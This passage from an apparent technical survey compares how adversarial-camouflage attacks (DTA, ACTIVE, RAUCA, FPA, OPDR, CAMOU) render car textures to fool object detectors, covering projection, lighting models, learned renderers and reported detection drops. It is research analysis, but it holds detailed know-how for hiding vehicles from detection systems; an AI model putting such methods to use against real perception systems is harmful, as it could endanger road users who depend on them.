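DTA does not use UV maps. It optimizes a square of 16 by 16 texels, or 768 colour values, and repeats it over the whole car. Suryanto and colleagues chose a repeating pattern because it is easy to apply and looks similar from different angles.

For each view, a function called Repeated Texture Projection fits the square T to the image with three matrices:

P = M_rotate · M_scale · M_shift · T

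The shift sets where the pattern starts, the scale sets its size, and the rotation tilts it in 3D to match the camera pose. Where the result runs past the edge of the square, the function continues from the opposite edge, so the pattern repeats across the image. The program then trims the pattern to the car's outline and passes it to a learned renderer, which adds light and shadow.

This treats the car as one flat, tilted sheet. Suryanto and colleagues calibrate the matrices so that the sheet matches most of the car's flat surface, but it cannot follow the side, the bonnet and the roof at once. When they put the square on a car in CARLA, they use Unreal Engine's "world-aligned texture", which places the pattern according to each point's position in 3D. The optimizer and the simulator therefore lay the same square on the car differently. They acknowledge that the projection can be inaccurate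 on complex shapes, and they randomly vary the shift, scale and rotation so that the square works under many alignments.

In return, the square also works on cars it wasn't optimized on. Suryanto and colleagues optimized it on a Toyota Camry and tested it on an Audi TT. AP@0.5 fell from 85% to 18% on the SSD detector, from 94% to 41% on Faster R-CNN, and from 94% to 56% on Mask R-CNN. A random square lowered the same scores to 52%, 69% and 74%, so on Mask R-CNN it produced roughly half the drop of the optimized square.

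### Three projections instead of one

In ACTIVE, Suryanto and colleagues replaced the flat sheet with triplanar mapping, a technique that game developers use to texture terrain. It projects the square along three perpendicular axes. CARLA supplies a depth image, which records the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel, and the program then works through four steps:

1. It uses the depth and the camera's position to compute the 3D point that each pixel shows.
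2. It compares neighbouring points to find the surface normal, the direction in which the surface faces.
3. It picks the axis on which the normal has its largest component, ignoring the sign, and drops that coordinate.
4. It divides the other two coordinates by the size of the square and keeps the remainders, which give a position within the square.

Suppose a pixel shows a point on a car door at (2.3, 0.9, 1.1) metres, the surface normal there is (0.1, 0.97, 0.2), and the square pattern is half a metre wide. The second component of the normal is the largest, so the program drops the second coordinate, 0.9, and keeps 2.3 and 1.1. Dividing these by 0.5 leaves remainders of 0.3 and 0.1, so the point falls 60% of the way across the square and 20% of the way up. In ACTIVE's square of 64 by 64 texels, the pixel takes its colour from around position (38.4, 12.8). The roof faces upwards, so for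 a point there the program would drop the height instead.

Common versions of triplanar mapping blend the three projections where they meet. ACTIVE's published algorithm uses only one projection at each pixel, so the pattern changes abruptly where the body turns from facing one axis to facing another.

A sloping surface still stretches the pattern by a factor of 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the normal and the chosen axis. This factor cannot exceed √3 (about 1.73), because the program always picks the axis along which the normal has its largest component. Projection along a single fixed axis has no such limit, and it stretches the pattern into long streaks on surfaces almost parallel to that axis.

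The optimizer and the simulator now use similar projections, but they can still align the pattern differently. ACTIVE's algorithm uses coordinates fixed to the world, so the pattern would shift on the car's surface if the car parked elsewhere, whereas real paint would not. Random shifts and changes of scale during the optimization prepare the square pattern for different alignments but do not tune it to any particular one. Zhou and colleagues still found a noticeable difference between ACTIVE's rendered patterns and the same patterns in Unreal Engine.

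Suryanto and colleagues measured how much triplanar mapping strengthens their ACTIVE attack, averaging the results from five versions of their loss. YOLOv3's AP was 59% with neither triplanar mapping nor random changes to the brightness, contrast, size and position of the rendered image. The mapping alone lowered AP to 46%, the random changes alone lowered it slightly more, to 41%, and the two together lowered it to 24%.

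ACTIVE's square also works well on vehicles other than the five cars Suryanto and colleagues optimized it on. YOLOv3's AP was 19.5% on one of those five, the Audi e-Tron, and 22.6% on five new cars in new scenes. On the new cars, AP was 32.2% with DTA's square and 66.9% with a random one.

### One vehicle or many

A UV map can put one pattern on the bonnet and another on the doors. Liu and colleagues think this is a major advantage for cars, which look very different from the front and the side, because a repeated square has to work on every part of the body from every angle. But each view improves only the part of a UV map that it shows. This effect is visible in the textures from *UNDREAM* (2025), which connects Unreal Engine to a differentiable renderer. A repeated square has far fewer colours to learn. It also appears all over the car, so almost every view can improve all of it.

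Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on vehicles other than the e-Tron. They made a new RAUCA texture for each vehicle and tested it against ACTIVE:

| Vehicle | Unpainted | ACTIVE | RAUCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi A2 | 70.1% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Nissan Patrol | 62.2% | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Boat | 85.8% | 69.8% | 14.5% |
| Plane | 94.9% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

The figures are AP@0.5 for the vehicle's class, averaged over six detectors. Zhou and colleagues attribute ACTIVE's weaker results partly to its inconsistent projection. But RAUCA was also trained on images from many kinds of weather and used a lighting network adjusted to each vehicle, so it is unclear from this test how much of its lead comes from the UV map. A fair test would use the same lighting, loss and training images for both mappings.

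A UV map is the better choice for an attacker who wants to paint one known car, provided the 3D model and its layout match the real bodywork. But RAUCA needs a new texture for each vehicle, and usually some retraining of its lighting network, whereas one ACTIVE square can be used on many cars with only a small measured loss.

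## Explicit models of light, shadow and material

The mapping determines where each texel appears in the image. Its brightness there depends on the light, anything that blocks the light, and the paint. Several research groups have added formulas for these effects to the renderer. The formulas are well understood, but there is little direct evidence of how much they strengthen an attack.

### The rendering equation

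Most of these formulas simplify the rendering equation, which James Kajiya and a group led by David Immel published independently in 1986. It gives the light L_o that leaves a surface point p in the direction ω_o, towards the camera:

L_o(p, ω_o) = L_e(p, ω_o) + ∫ f(p, ω_i, ω_o) · L_i(p, ω_i) · (ω_i · n) dω_i

L_e is the light the surface emits, which is zero for ordinary paint. The integral adds up the light L_i that arrives from every direction ω_i above the surface. The factor ω_i · n is the cosine of the angle between ω_i and the surface normal n. Light that arrives at a slant contributes less because it spreads over a larger area.

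The function f is the material's BRDF (bidirectional reflectance distribution function), which specifies how much of the light arriving from ω_i leaves towards ω_o. Matt paint reflects diffusely, scattering light equally in all directions, so its BRDF is a constant, ρ/π. Here ρ is the albedo, the share of the arriving light that the surface reflects, with separate values for red, green and blue. A mirror reflects specularly, sending light from each direction out in a single direction.

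In car paint, the pigment scatters light diffusely, and the clear lacquer on top adds a specular reflection of the sun and sky. This reflection has the colour of the light source, so repainting the car under the lacquer does not change it.

If light reaches the surface only directly from its source, the albedo comes out of the integral, and the equation shrinks to

L_o = ρ · s + h

where s is the brightness factor and h is the specular reflection, or highlight. A change in albedo then produces a proportional change in the light that leaves the surface.

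Light that bounces between painted surfaces breaks this rule. Suppose a patch on a car door faces a patch on the wing mirror. Their albedos are ρ₁ and ρ₂, each receives one unit of direct light, and each passes 20% of the light it reflects to the other. The brightness of the door patch is then

B₁ = ρ₁ (1 + 0.2 ρ₂) / (1 − 0.04 ρ₁ρ₂)

With ρ₁ = 0.5, repainting the mirror from an albedo of 0.1 to 0.9 raises the door's brightness from 0.51 to 0.60. A renderer that follows only one bounce gives 0.50 in both cases. The true matrix ∂R/∂T therefore links door pixels to mirror texels, and its entries change with the paint. The effect is usually small on a car, because most of the bodywork curves outwards and few painted parts face each other.

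Even the full equation does not cover light that passes through a window, scatters beneath a surface, or changes colour in a fluorescent dye.

### What a highlight does to the gradient

Two neighbouring texels with albedos of 0.9 and 0.1 have a contrast of 0.8. If the brightness factor is 0.6, the camera receives 0.54 and 0.06, so the contrast falls to 0.48. Each pixel's derivative with respect to its texel is 0.6.

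A weak highlight of 0.3 raises the pixels to 0.84 and 0.36. The pattern looks paler, but its contrast and derivatives stay the same. A highlight of 0.5 would raise the first pixel to 1.04, but the camera records at most 1.0 (pure white), so the contrast falls to 0.44 and the derivative for the first texel drops to zero. A highlight of 1.0 turns both pixels white, and the pattern disappears.

A zero derivative can also keep gradient descent from finding a useful change. With the highlight at 0.5, darkening the first texel from 0.9 to 0.7 would lower its pixel to 0.92, which could change the detector's output. But gradient descent only measures the effect of a tiny change, which would leave the pixel white. Optimizing over many views helps because highlights move across the bodywork as the camera moves, so a texel rendered white in one view usually has a nonzero gradient in another.

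A renderer that doesn't model highlights wrongly assigns a derivative of 0.6 to a texel that a real camera would record as white.

Renderers differ mainly in how much of the arriving light L_i they keep:

| Model of light | What it needs | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Constant light | One brightness for the whole scene | All shading, so a ball looks like a flat disc |
| Distant lamp | A direction and a strength | Cast shadows and the rest of the sky |
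| Point light | A position and a strength | Cast shadows and the rest of the sky |
| Spherical harmonics | A few dozen numbers per colour | Cast shadows and sharp detail in the light |
| Environment map | An image of the light from every direction | Light from nearby objects, and cast shadows unless the program computes them separately |
| Full light transport | The shape and material of everything nearby, and all the light sources | Only what the rendering equation itself leaves out |

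### Fitting the light with a colour chart

The simplest way to match a real scene is to replace the integral with two numbers per colour channel. *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2019) does this for a poster that makes a tracker lose the person walking in front of the poster. The tracker, GOTURN, predicts where a person is in one video frame from their position in the previous frame. Wiyatno and Xu had full access to its weights.

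For each channel, the model is

y = g · x + o

where x is the texture's value, y is the pixel's value, g is a gain and o is an offset. The gain is also the derivative that the optimizer needs. During optimization, the gains came from Gazebo, a robotics simulator. The model assumes a matt poster, one distant light like the sun, and an exposure that leaves no pixel fully white.

Before each real-world test, Wiyatno and Xu fitted the gain and offset by filming a colour chart. For example, if the chart's red values of 0.2 and 0.8 appear on camera as 0.25 and 0.67, the gain is 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.7 and the offset is 0.11. They then used these values to correct the camera's frames. They call this step optional and say it shows the attack under the best conditions, but a real attacker could not correct the frames of someone else's camera.

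With this help, the tracker locked strongly onto the poster in 57 of 80 runs with a stationary drone. When the drone used the tracker to follow the person, this happened in only 6 of 18 runs. Wiyatno and Xu attribute the weaker result to motion blur, uneven light and specular reflections, all of which their model leaves out.

The poster was a picture on a 50-inch television, which makes the test less informative about paint. A television emits its picture, so the pattern belongs to the emission term, L_e, in the rendering equation. Room light adds glare to the screen but does not scale the brightness of the pattern. On a painted surface, halving the light would halve the contrast between two texels, at least until the camera adjusted its exposure.

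Wiyatno and Xu also varied the range of lighting in simulation. A narrower range had little effect on the attack's strength, while a wider one made the optimization converge much more slowly.

### Light from the whole sky

Outdoors, light reaches a car from the whole sky as well as the sun. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) represented such light with 49 spherical harmonics for each colour channel. These are smooth patterns on a sphere that add together to describe light, much as sine waves add together to describe sound. The first pattern is constant, the next three vary from one side of the sphere to the other, and later ones capture finer detail.

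For a matt surface, the pixel's value is

I = ρ · Σ U_lm A_l Y_lm(n)

Here Y_lm is a pattern with level of detail l, evaluated in the direction n that the surface faces, and U_lm is the amount of that pattern in the light. The index m distinguishes patterns with the same level of detail. The fixed weight A_l measures how much of that detail remains after reflection from a matt surface. The weights for levels 0 to 4 are 3.14, 2.09, 0.79, 0 and −0.13, so a matt surface blurs out almost all fine detail in the light. The first few levels can therefore reproduce a matt object's appearance to within about 1%.

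The derivative with respect to albedo is the sum, with no approximation. Liu and colleagues also derived exact formulas for the derivatives with respect to the light and the surface normals. Their renderer could handle more than 100,000 variables, while OpenDR, an older differentiable renderer, ran out of memory beyond 3,500.

The renderer trades some realism for this efficiency. It gives each mesh face a single colour and ignores objects that block the light, so it produces no cast shadows. The short list of patterns would also work poorly for lacquered paint, which can reflect a building's sharp outline, whereas matt paint would blur it.

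Liu and colleagues used the renderer to attack classifiers by changing the lighting or shape while keeping the texture fixed. In one example, a change in lighting changed ResNet-101's label from "t-shirt" to "miniskirt". They also optimized lighting for a few views of an object and tested it on 500 views. Lighting optimized for one view succeeded in 29.4% of unseen views, and lighting optimized for five succeeded in 64.2%. They could also find lighting that caused mistakes using a daylight model with only three settings, for haze and the position of the sun, although this was harder.

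An attacker who changes only a car's texture can't control the weather. But if lighting alone can cause a mistake, a test of the texture under unusual lighting needs the same car without the adversarial texture as a control.

Liu and colleagues also provide some evidence that the formula resembles real light. They trained classifiers with and without extra rendered images, then tested them on 500 real photographs of oranges under patterned light from a projector. Accuracy was 4.6% without the extra images, 40.4% with 100 images rendered under random light, and 65.8% with 100 rendered under adversarial light. The test covered only one kind of fruit in a laboratory.

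### Randomizing light and gloss

*Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* brings highlights into the optimization. Its attack, FPA (the Flexible Physical-camouflage Attack), uses PyTorch3D with Phong shading, a standard formula that adds a highlight to diffuse light:

pixel = (a + b · max(n · d, 0)) · T + c · max(r · v, 0)^q

As in the Neural Mesh Renderer, a is ambient light, b is the strength of a lamp in direction d, and T is the texture's colour. The new term adds a highlight, which is brightest when the camera direction v matches r, the direction in which a mirror would reflect the lamp's light. c sets the strength of the highlight, and q sets how narrow it is. With q = 64, the highlight falls to 38% of its peak when v is 10 degrees away from r, and to 2% at 20 degrees.

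FPA lights each image with a randomly selected point light, distant lamp or uniform light. It samples the light's intensity from 0.2 to 5 and the material's reflectivity from 0.5 to 1.5. This is a form of EOT that also randomizes lighting and reflectivity.

The FPA paper criticizes earlier attacks for adjusting brightness only after rendering the car, which omits the shadows that some parts of the body cast on others. Ordinary Phong shading omits them too, because it uses the direction a face points without testing whether another part, such as a wing mirror, blocks the light.

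In a test with light intensities from 0.5 to 5, FPA fooled YOLOv5 in 96.3% to 97.9% of images, while an unpainted car escaped detection in less than 2%. The success rate varied little, but the test used the same renderer as the optimization and stayed within the same range of intensities. It also didn't include a texture optimized under fixed light for comparison, so it doesn't show that the randomization kept the success rate steady.

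Another part of FPA probably explains more of its strength. Instead of adjusting texels directly, FPA trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image, to produce the texture. The paper also reports a version with the usual direct optimization. The table shows AP@0.5 on CARLA images:

| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | 26.5% | 56.3% | 54.5% |
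| RAUCA | 20.9% | 14.8% | 44.1% |
| FPA, direct optimization | 52.7% | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| FPA, diffusion model | 15.9% | 8.8% | 31.9% |

When FPA optimizes the texture directly, without the diffusion model, it is weaker than FCA on two of the three detectors, even though FCA's lighting is much cruder. This suggests that realistic light is not the main source of FPA's strength. The comparison is rough, however, because FCA took its gradients from YOLOv3 and FPA from YOLOv5, and the test used a different renderer for each attack's texture.

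FPA also beat the older attacks on a 1:24 model car covered with printed patterns. YOLOv5's AP was 44.2% with FPA and 58.6% with RAUCA, while Faster R-CNN's was 52.9% with FPA and 75.8% with RAUCA. But YOLOv5's AP with FPA was about 35 points higher on the model car than in simulation. This large gap remained despite the randomized light and gloss, though printing and cutting out the patterns may account for some of it.

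### Adding a physically based renderer

PAV-Camou, the 2025 attack by Liu, Yan and colleagues that adjusts UV coordinates to reduce stretching, combines PyTorch3D with a physically based renderer. The aim is to train on images with realistic light and surface detail while getting gradients from a differentiable renderer.

A simplified example shows why such a pairing could work. Suppose the realistic renderer gives a texel a brightness factor of 0.3 and a highlight of 0.2, while the differentiable renderer gives it a factor of 0.6 and no highlight. The program could run the detector on the realistic image and then use the differentiable renderer's derivative to update the texture. The update would be twice the correct size, but it would have the right sign because both brightness factors are positive. The main error would be in the balance between texels, because a texel in deep shadow would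 have as much influence as one in full sun, and a texel hidden by a highlight would still receive a gradient.

PAV-Camou's turntable test compared UV layouts, so it does not measure what the second renderer contributed.

### Shading with a BRDF

Liu and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology built a renderer called OPDR (Optical Imaging Physical Process Driven Differentiable Renderer) and used it in their May 2026 attack. It combines the soft rasterization described earlier with a BRDF, and covers both direct light and light reflected from the surroundings.

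They define the BRDF as a ratio:

f = dL_r / dE_i

dE_i is the light that falls on a tiny patch of surface from one direction, and dL_r is the light that the patch reflects in another. The BRDF depends on both directions and on the wavelength. It can describe any mixture of diffuse and specular reflection once someone has measured or estimated it for the material, whereas Phong shading fixes the shape of the highlight in advance.

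For each image, OPDR takes the 3D model, its position relative to the camera, its texture, and a record of the scene's lighting. CARLA supplies the position and the lighting record. The images cover 80 places, each at noon and at dawn or dusk, in both sunny and overcast weather. The attack used 60 places for optimization and the other 20 for testing.

Liu and colleagues also provide the most relevant comparison of renderers. They optimized the textures of several older attacks again with OPDR, keeping the original loss functions, and the attacks succeeded more often than with their original renderers. This is better evidence than comparing complete attacks, which also differ in their loss functions.

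The comparison still can't isolate the effect of the BRDF, because OPDR also changes how the renderer treats edges and, for attacks such as FCA, replaces per-face colours with a UV map. A cleaner test would compare OPDR with its full BRDF against OPDR with plain diffuse shading, keeping everything else the same. CARLA also supplied the lighting for optimization and rendered the test images, which gave the lighting model an advantage it would not have on a real street.

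### Tracing paths of light

None of these renderers solves the whole rendering equation, but path tracing comes much closer. The program sends random paths out from each pixel, lets them bounce from surface to surface until they reach a light source, and averages the light they carry. If a quarter of the paths from a point on a car door towards the sun hit a tree, that point gets three-quarters of the direct sunlight. Soft-edged shadows and reflections between the door and the wing mirror therefore need no separate formulas.

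Mitsuba 3, an open-source research renderer, can also differentiate path-traced images. Each bounce multiplies the light on a path by the reflectance of the surface it hits. A path that meets two matt patches carries light proportional to ρ₁ρ₂, so its derivative with respect to ρ₁ is proportional to ρ₂. Adding these derivatives over all paths accounts for light reflected between distant texels, which a one-bounce renderer misses.

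The hardest part of differentiable path tracing is handling the discontinuities at moving outlines and shadows. A texture attack on a fixed car leaves both in place, so the renderer can differentiate each path in the ordinary way.

Path tracing still requires a lot of computation. A 512 by 512 pixel image, with 64 paths per pixel and four bounces per path, requires about 67 million searches for the next surface. A rasterizer only has to find one visible surface for each of the 262,144 pixels.

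Random paths also make the image noisy, and the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of paths. If the light carried by individual paths has a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging 64 of them leaves an error of about 0.025, and halving that error takes 256 paths.

The gradient is noisy too. If the program uses the same paths for the image and its derivative, their errors are correlated and may not cancel out, even over many steps. Using separate paths removes this correlation but takes roughly twice the computation. The gradient may still be slightly wrong, because a detector's average response to noisy images can differ from its response to a clean one.

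If the car is fixed and the program ignores light that bounces between painted surfaces, the brightness factor s and the highlight h do not depend on the texture. A path tracer could then compute both once for each view, and a rasterizer could reuse them at every step. This would give the texture realistic shadows and reflections at close to the rasterizer's usual speed. Networks that learn lighting from CARLA images are meant to produce a similar result without tracing any light.

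*MeshAdv* used an earlier version of Mitsuba, but only for testing. FPA, PAV-Camou and OPDR get their texture gradients from rasterizers, so their results provide little evidence about what a differentiable path tracer would add.

### Knowing the real paint and light

In the CARLA simulator, a program can look up the sun's position and the car's material, but in a real scene someone has to measure or guess them.

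Modelling the paint requires at least two measurements. One is the albedo of each printed colour, which may differ from the colour on the screen. The other is the gloss, and measuring it properly requires photographing a sample with the camera and lamp in many positions. FPA's range of reflectivity, from 0.5 to 1.5, does not correspond to any particular paint. Such a range makes the attack more robust only if the real material falls inside it. If the range is much too wide, the optimization is partly wasted on conditions that never occur.

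Light is harder to model because it changes after the car leaves the workshop. Its overall strength may matter less than shadows do, since cameras adjust their exposure. A car in even shade, with a brightness factor of 0.2, looks much like one at 0.6 if the camera triples its exposure. A shadow across part of the car is a bigger problem. If the bonnet is at 0.6 and the door is at 0.2, no single exposure can restore the original contrast on both, and the pattern on the door keeps only a third of the contrast of the pattern on the bonnet. Realistic cast shadows are therefore more important in an outdoor renderer than the exact strength of the sun, but neither Phong shading nor spherical harmonics produces them. Relightable Gaussian splatting instead estimates light and material from photographs.

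An attacker can also choose a material that is easier to model. The Harbin group printed the OPDR texture on matt film, which reduces highlights, and tested it on a 1:18 model car. The attack brought the detector's confidence below 50% in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the type of detector, compared with 77% to 82% in CARLA. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the loss to differences between the CARLA scenes and the places where they photographed the car.

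## Networks trained to imitate a simulator

The CARLA driving simulator renders realistic shadows and gloss, but it provides no gradient with respect to the texture. A neural network trained to imitate the simulator's output can provide one instead. How well this works depends on how much of the pipeline the network has to imitate.

### One network for the simulator and the detector

*CAMOU* (Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues, 2018) used a single network, called a clone, to imitate the simulator and the detector together. The clone takes a texture, a background and a vehicle, and outputs one number, an estimate of the detector's score. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the method as a loop:

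1. Paint the simulated vehicle with each texture tried so far, view it from many positions, and record the real detector's scores.
2. Train the clone to predict those scores.
3. Use the clone's gradient to find a texture with a low predicted score, averaged over the positions.
4. Score the new texture with the real simulator and detector, add it to the collection, and start again. At the end, keep the texture with the lowest real score.

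The attacker needs only the detector's scores, so the method works in the black-box setting. However, the clone's gradient can be wrong even when its predictions are accurate, because training fits only the scores, not their slopes. Suppose the clone's prediction differs from the true score by 0.01 · sin(100t), where t is the brightness of one texel. The prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by as much as 1. Step 3 also tends to find textures whose scores the clone underestimates, because those look like successful attacks.

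This seems to be what happened in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020). Wu and colleagues tried to reproduce CAMOU without its code, and their clone was accurate only within a small range of colours. After a few updates, its gradients were no longer useful and the textures fooled only the clone. Their clone may have differed from CAMOU's. When Suryanto and colleagues rebuilt CAMOU with its original clone architecture to compare it with DTA, its textures did beat a random pattern slightly.

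In *CCA*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), two of whom had worked on CAMOU, give two more reasons for the weakness. The clone and the texture depend on each other, so training them in turn can leave both stuck at a poor solution. The simulator also adds randomness to its images, so one texture can receive several different scores, while the clone always predicts the same score for it.

### Searching without a gradient

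Wu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It makes random changes to a set of patterns, scores them in CARLA, and builds the next set from the best. This removes the clone and its errors, but the scores don't show which texels to change.

A small random change to all 768 colour values of a 16 by 16 square typically shifts the score about 3.6% (1/√768) as much as an equally large change along the gradient, and half of the random changes shift it the wrong way. A genetic algorithm can make large jumps that gradient descent would not, but it still needs many renders to get the information that one gradient would provide.

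As a compromise, Hu and colleagues estimated the gradient by sampling many patterns around the current one, scoring each in the simulator, and combining the results. Halving the error of this estimate takes four times as many samples, as with the noise in path tracing.

They used the method to paint one car so that detectors would miss the other cars in the scene, which is an unusual goal. At new locations, YOLOv3's mean confidence in the unpainted cars was 57.1% beside a car in an ordinary colour, 54.1% beside one with a random pattern and 53.3% beside one with the optimized pattern. The optimized pattern therefore lowered confidence by only 0.8 points more than a random one. But this is weak evidence about the search method, because a car's paint probably affects the detection of its neighbours much less than its own.

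### Inside the Differentiable Transformation Network

DTA's network imitates only the simulator. The attack takes exact gradients from the real detector, so the attacker needs the detector's weights. Each training image also gives the network 786,432 colour values to match (512 × 512 pixels in three channels), compared with one score per image for CAMOU's clone.

The network, which Suryanto and colleagues call the Differentiable Transformation Network (DTN), has two inputs. The first is a reference image of the car in CARLA, painted one flat colour, with everything outside its outline blacked out. The second is the expected texture, the pattern after DTA has projected it onto the image and trimmed it to the same outline.

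Only the reference image goes through the trained layers. They form a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a smaller set of features and then expands them to full size. The output has 12 channels at every pixel, which the program reads as four maps with three colour channels each. It then applies the maps to the expected texture T, one after another:

x = M · (max(T − S, 0) + A) + B

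The output at each pixel is (texture − S + A) × M + B. If S and A are zero at a pixel on the bonnet, M is 0.6 and B is 0.15, a texture value of 0.9 gives 0.69 and a value of 0.8 gives 0.63. On the windscreen, M would be zero and B would be the colour of the seats behind the glass, so the texture would have no effect.

In the maps that Suryanto and colleagues display, M removes the texture from the wheels and the interior, and B restores those parts from the reference image, without anyone having to mark which parts of the car are painted. The shadow of a tree across the door also survives, because it is visible in the reference image.

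The autoencoder never receives the expected texture. Suryanto and colleagues chose this design to prevent overfitting, and it also keeps the gradient simple. The four maps don't change with the texture, so the derivative of a pixel with respect to its texture value is M where T is greater than S, and zero where T is smaller. If the texture went through the autoencoder, the derivative would also depend on how dozens of trained filters respond to it, and DTN could have the same gradient problems as CAMOU's clone.

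The design also limits what the network can render. Each pixel depends on the texture only at that pixel, and each colour channel only on the same channel of the texture. DTN therefore cannot learn to render a red wing mirror tinting a white door, or a blur that mixes neighbouring parts of the pattern.

### Why the training cars are plain

Suryanto and colleagues placed a Toyota Camry at 75 locations in one CARLA town and viewed it from eight angles, 5 metres away and 15 degrees above. They painted it in 50 random flat colours at each location, which produced 30,000 images. Each training example consists of a reference image, a new flat colour, and a target, which is CARLA's image of the same scene with only the car's paint changed to that colour.

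Patterned cars would have added a mapping error to these examples. DTA and CARLA place the square differently on the car, so the input might have a white patch where the target has a black one. If this happened often, the network could reduce its average error by drawing everything closer to grey, and would learn too little contrast. A flat colour looks the same however the program projects it, so any difference between the input and the target must come from the light, the material or the camera.

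But flat colours hide other errors for the same reason. A plain red door looks almost the same when blurred, so the training images contain almost no information about blur. On a real road, a camera mixes neighbouring texels when the car is far away or moving, which lowers the pattern's contrast.

Colour bleeding, the tint that one painted surface casts on another, is also hidden. In the earlier example of a door facing a wing mirror, the door's brightness ranged from 0.51 to 0.60 depending on the mirror's paint. A network trained on a car with a uniform albedo of 0.5 could match the door's brightness by setting M slightly too high, but it would then render the door at 0.56 whatever the mirror's colour. This error is small, so the missing blur is probably the more serious problem.

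### How accurate the network is

Suryanto and colleagues compared a plain autoencoder with two variants. One has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and the other has dense connections, which pass a layer's output to all later layers in its block. They trained all three kinds with two, three and four layers and repeated every run five times. Residual connections gave the lowest average error, followed by dense ones, and four layers worked best.

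The best network had a mean squared error of 0.00068 on new colours at 50 new locations, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This is a root-mean-square error of 0.026, or about 7 grey levels out of 255. The test used the same town, distance and camera height as the training. Its cars were also painted in flat colours, so it does not measure the error on patterns, the only kind of texture the attack uses.

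The error on the car itself is probably larger than 7 levels, because the average seems to include the black background, which is easy to predict. The loss also suggests that the background is included. Suryanto and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, which stays well above zero for mid-tones even when the prediction is perfect. It is 0.69 for a pixel value of 0.5 and 0.50 for a value of 0.2. The network's average test loss was only 0.059, so most pixels must have been almost pure black or white. If the car fills an eighth of the image and the background has no error, the error on the car is √(8 × 0.00068) = 0.074, or about 19 grey levels, which is still much less than the contrast of a typical adversarial texture.

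Using one fixed reference colour also gave a lower error than using several. With several colours, a dark pixel could be dark paint in the sun or pale paint in the shade. Even with one colour, a single pixel doesn't fully determine the lighting. If the reference paint has a value of 0.5 and a pixel shows 0.45, the surface could have M = 0.9 and no highlight, or M = 0.6 and a highlight of 0.15. A texel of 0.9 would appear as 0.81 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The network can only distinguish the two cases by using the surrounding pixels, for instance the shape of the highlight.

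Suryanto and colleagues did not optimize textures with the less accurate networks, so their comparison shows which design imitates CARLA best but not how much that accuracy strengthens the attack.

### Two maps and nine colours

For ACTIVE, the same group simplified DTN into the Neural Texture Renderer (NTR), which keeps only the multiplier and the final addition:

x = M · T + B

Where T is greater than S, the longer formula expands to M · T + M · (A − S) + B. Only the first term depends on the texture, so one map can replace S, A and B. The shorter formula also gives a gradient to texels darker than S, which receive none from the longer one. It has the same form as the equation for diffuse paint with a highlight, L_o = ρ · s + h, except that the network estimates the brightness factor and the highlight from an image.

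Suryanto and colleagues also reduced the training colours from 50 to nine: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta, yellow and a mid-grey for the reference image. They measured the effect of each change on 50 random colours using structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small regions and equals 1 for identical images.

| Renderer | Colours | Training images | Training time | SSIM |
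|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTN | 50 | 281,250 | 20.4 hours | 0.986 |
| DTN, fewer colours | 9 | 50,625 | 3.7 hours | 0.985 |
| NTR | 9 | 50,625 | 3.7 hours | 0.985 |

The saving of 82% matters because ACTIVE trains on five cars instead of one. (The numbers of cars, locations, camera positions and colours in the paper multiply to 40,500 training images, not 50,625, but going from 50 colours to nine saves 82% either way.)

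Nine colours are enough because the formula describes a straight line for each pixel and channel, and two points determine a line. A black car and a white car supply both points, so most of the 41 colours beyond those nine added little.

The similarity score penalizes brightness errors only lightly. Leaving out small constants, its brightness term for two regions with average brightness a and b is 2ab / (a² + b²). If the true brightness is 0.5 and the network renders 0.4, the term is still 0.976. A network could therefore make part of a car noticeably too dark and keep a high score.

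The simpler formula might also make the network unnecessary. CARLA could render each reference scene with a black car and again with a white one. The black image would give B, and the white image minus the black one would give M. For the 15,000 reference images in ACTIVE, this would take 30,000 renders, fewer than the 50,625 used to train NTR. The maps would be free of network error, but they would still assume that the simulator's response to paint is linear. A trained network needs only one image of each new scene, so it would require fewer renders if the attack used many more scenes. Suryanto and colleagues don't report a comparison with this simpler method.

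### DTA's results in CARLA

To test DTA, Suryanto and colleagues painted the Camry with the optimized square and placed it at 200 locations in four other CARLA towns. They viewed it from distances of 5, 10 and 15 metres and at three camera heights. CARLA drew the test images, so errors in DTN's lighting or in the projection could weaken the result. They also rebuilt CAMOU and the genetic search to produce squares of the same size. The table shows AP@0.5 for the two detectors that the attacks targeted:

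| Texture | EfficientDet-D0 | YOLOv4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 98% | 99% |
| Random pattern | 62% | 89% |
| CAMOU | 53% | 81% |
| Genetic search | 46% | 77% |
| DTA | 34% | 76% |

DTA lowered EfficientDet-D0's AP by 64 points. The random pattern alone lowered it by 36, so much of the drop comes from covering a car in coloured squares, which are rare in detectors' training photographs. The optimization accounts for the other 28 points.

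YOLOv4 was harder to fool, and DTA beat the genetic search by only one point on it, possibly because the two methods' weaknesses roughly offset each other. The genetic search scores every pattern on images rendered by CARLA itself, so it avoids renderer error but gets little information from each image. DTA gets a derivative for every texel, but from an image that differs from CARLA's in its lighting and in the position of the pattern.

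The gap was much larger in a later test for the ACTIVE paper, in which Suryanto and colleagues optimized all three kinds of square again for an Audi e-Tron and YOLOv3, this time with NTR as DTA's renderer. YOLOv3's AP was 70% with a random pattern, 59% with CAMOU, 58% with the genetic search and 33% with DTA. DTA was also the strongest of the four on SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which none of the attacks had targeted. A learned renderer therefore usually gives a clear advantage over a black-box search, but the advantage almost disappeared on YOLOv4.

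### The simulator's errors and the network's own

The renderer error of such a network has two parts:

prediction − photograph = (prediction − CARLA image) + (CARLA image − photograph)

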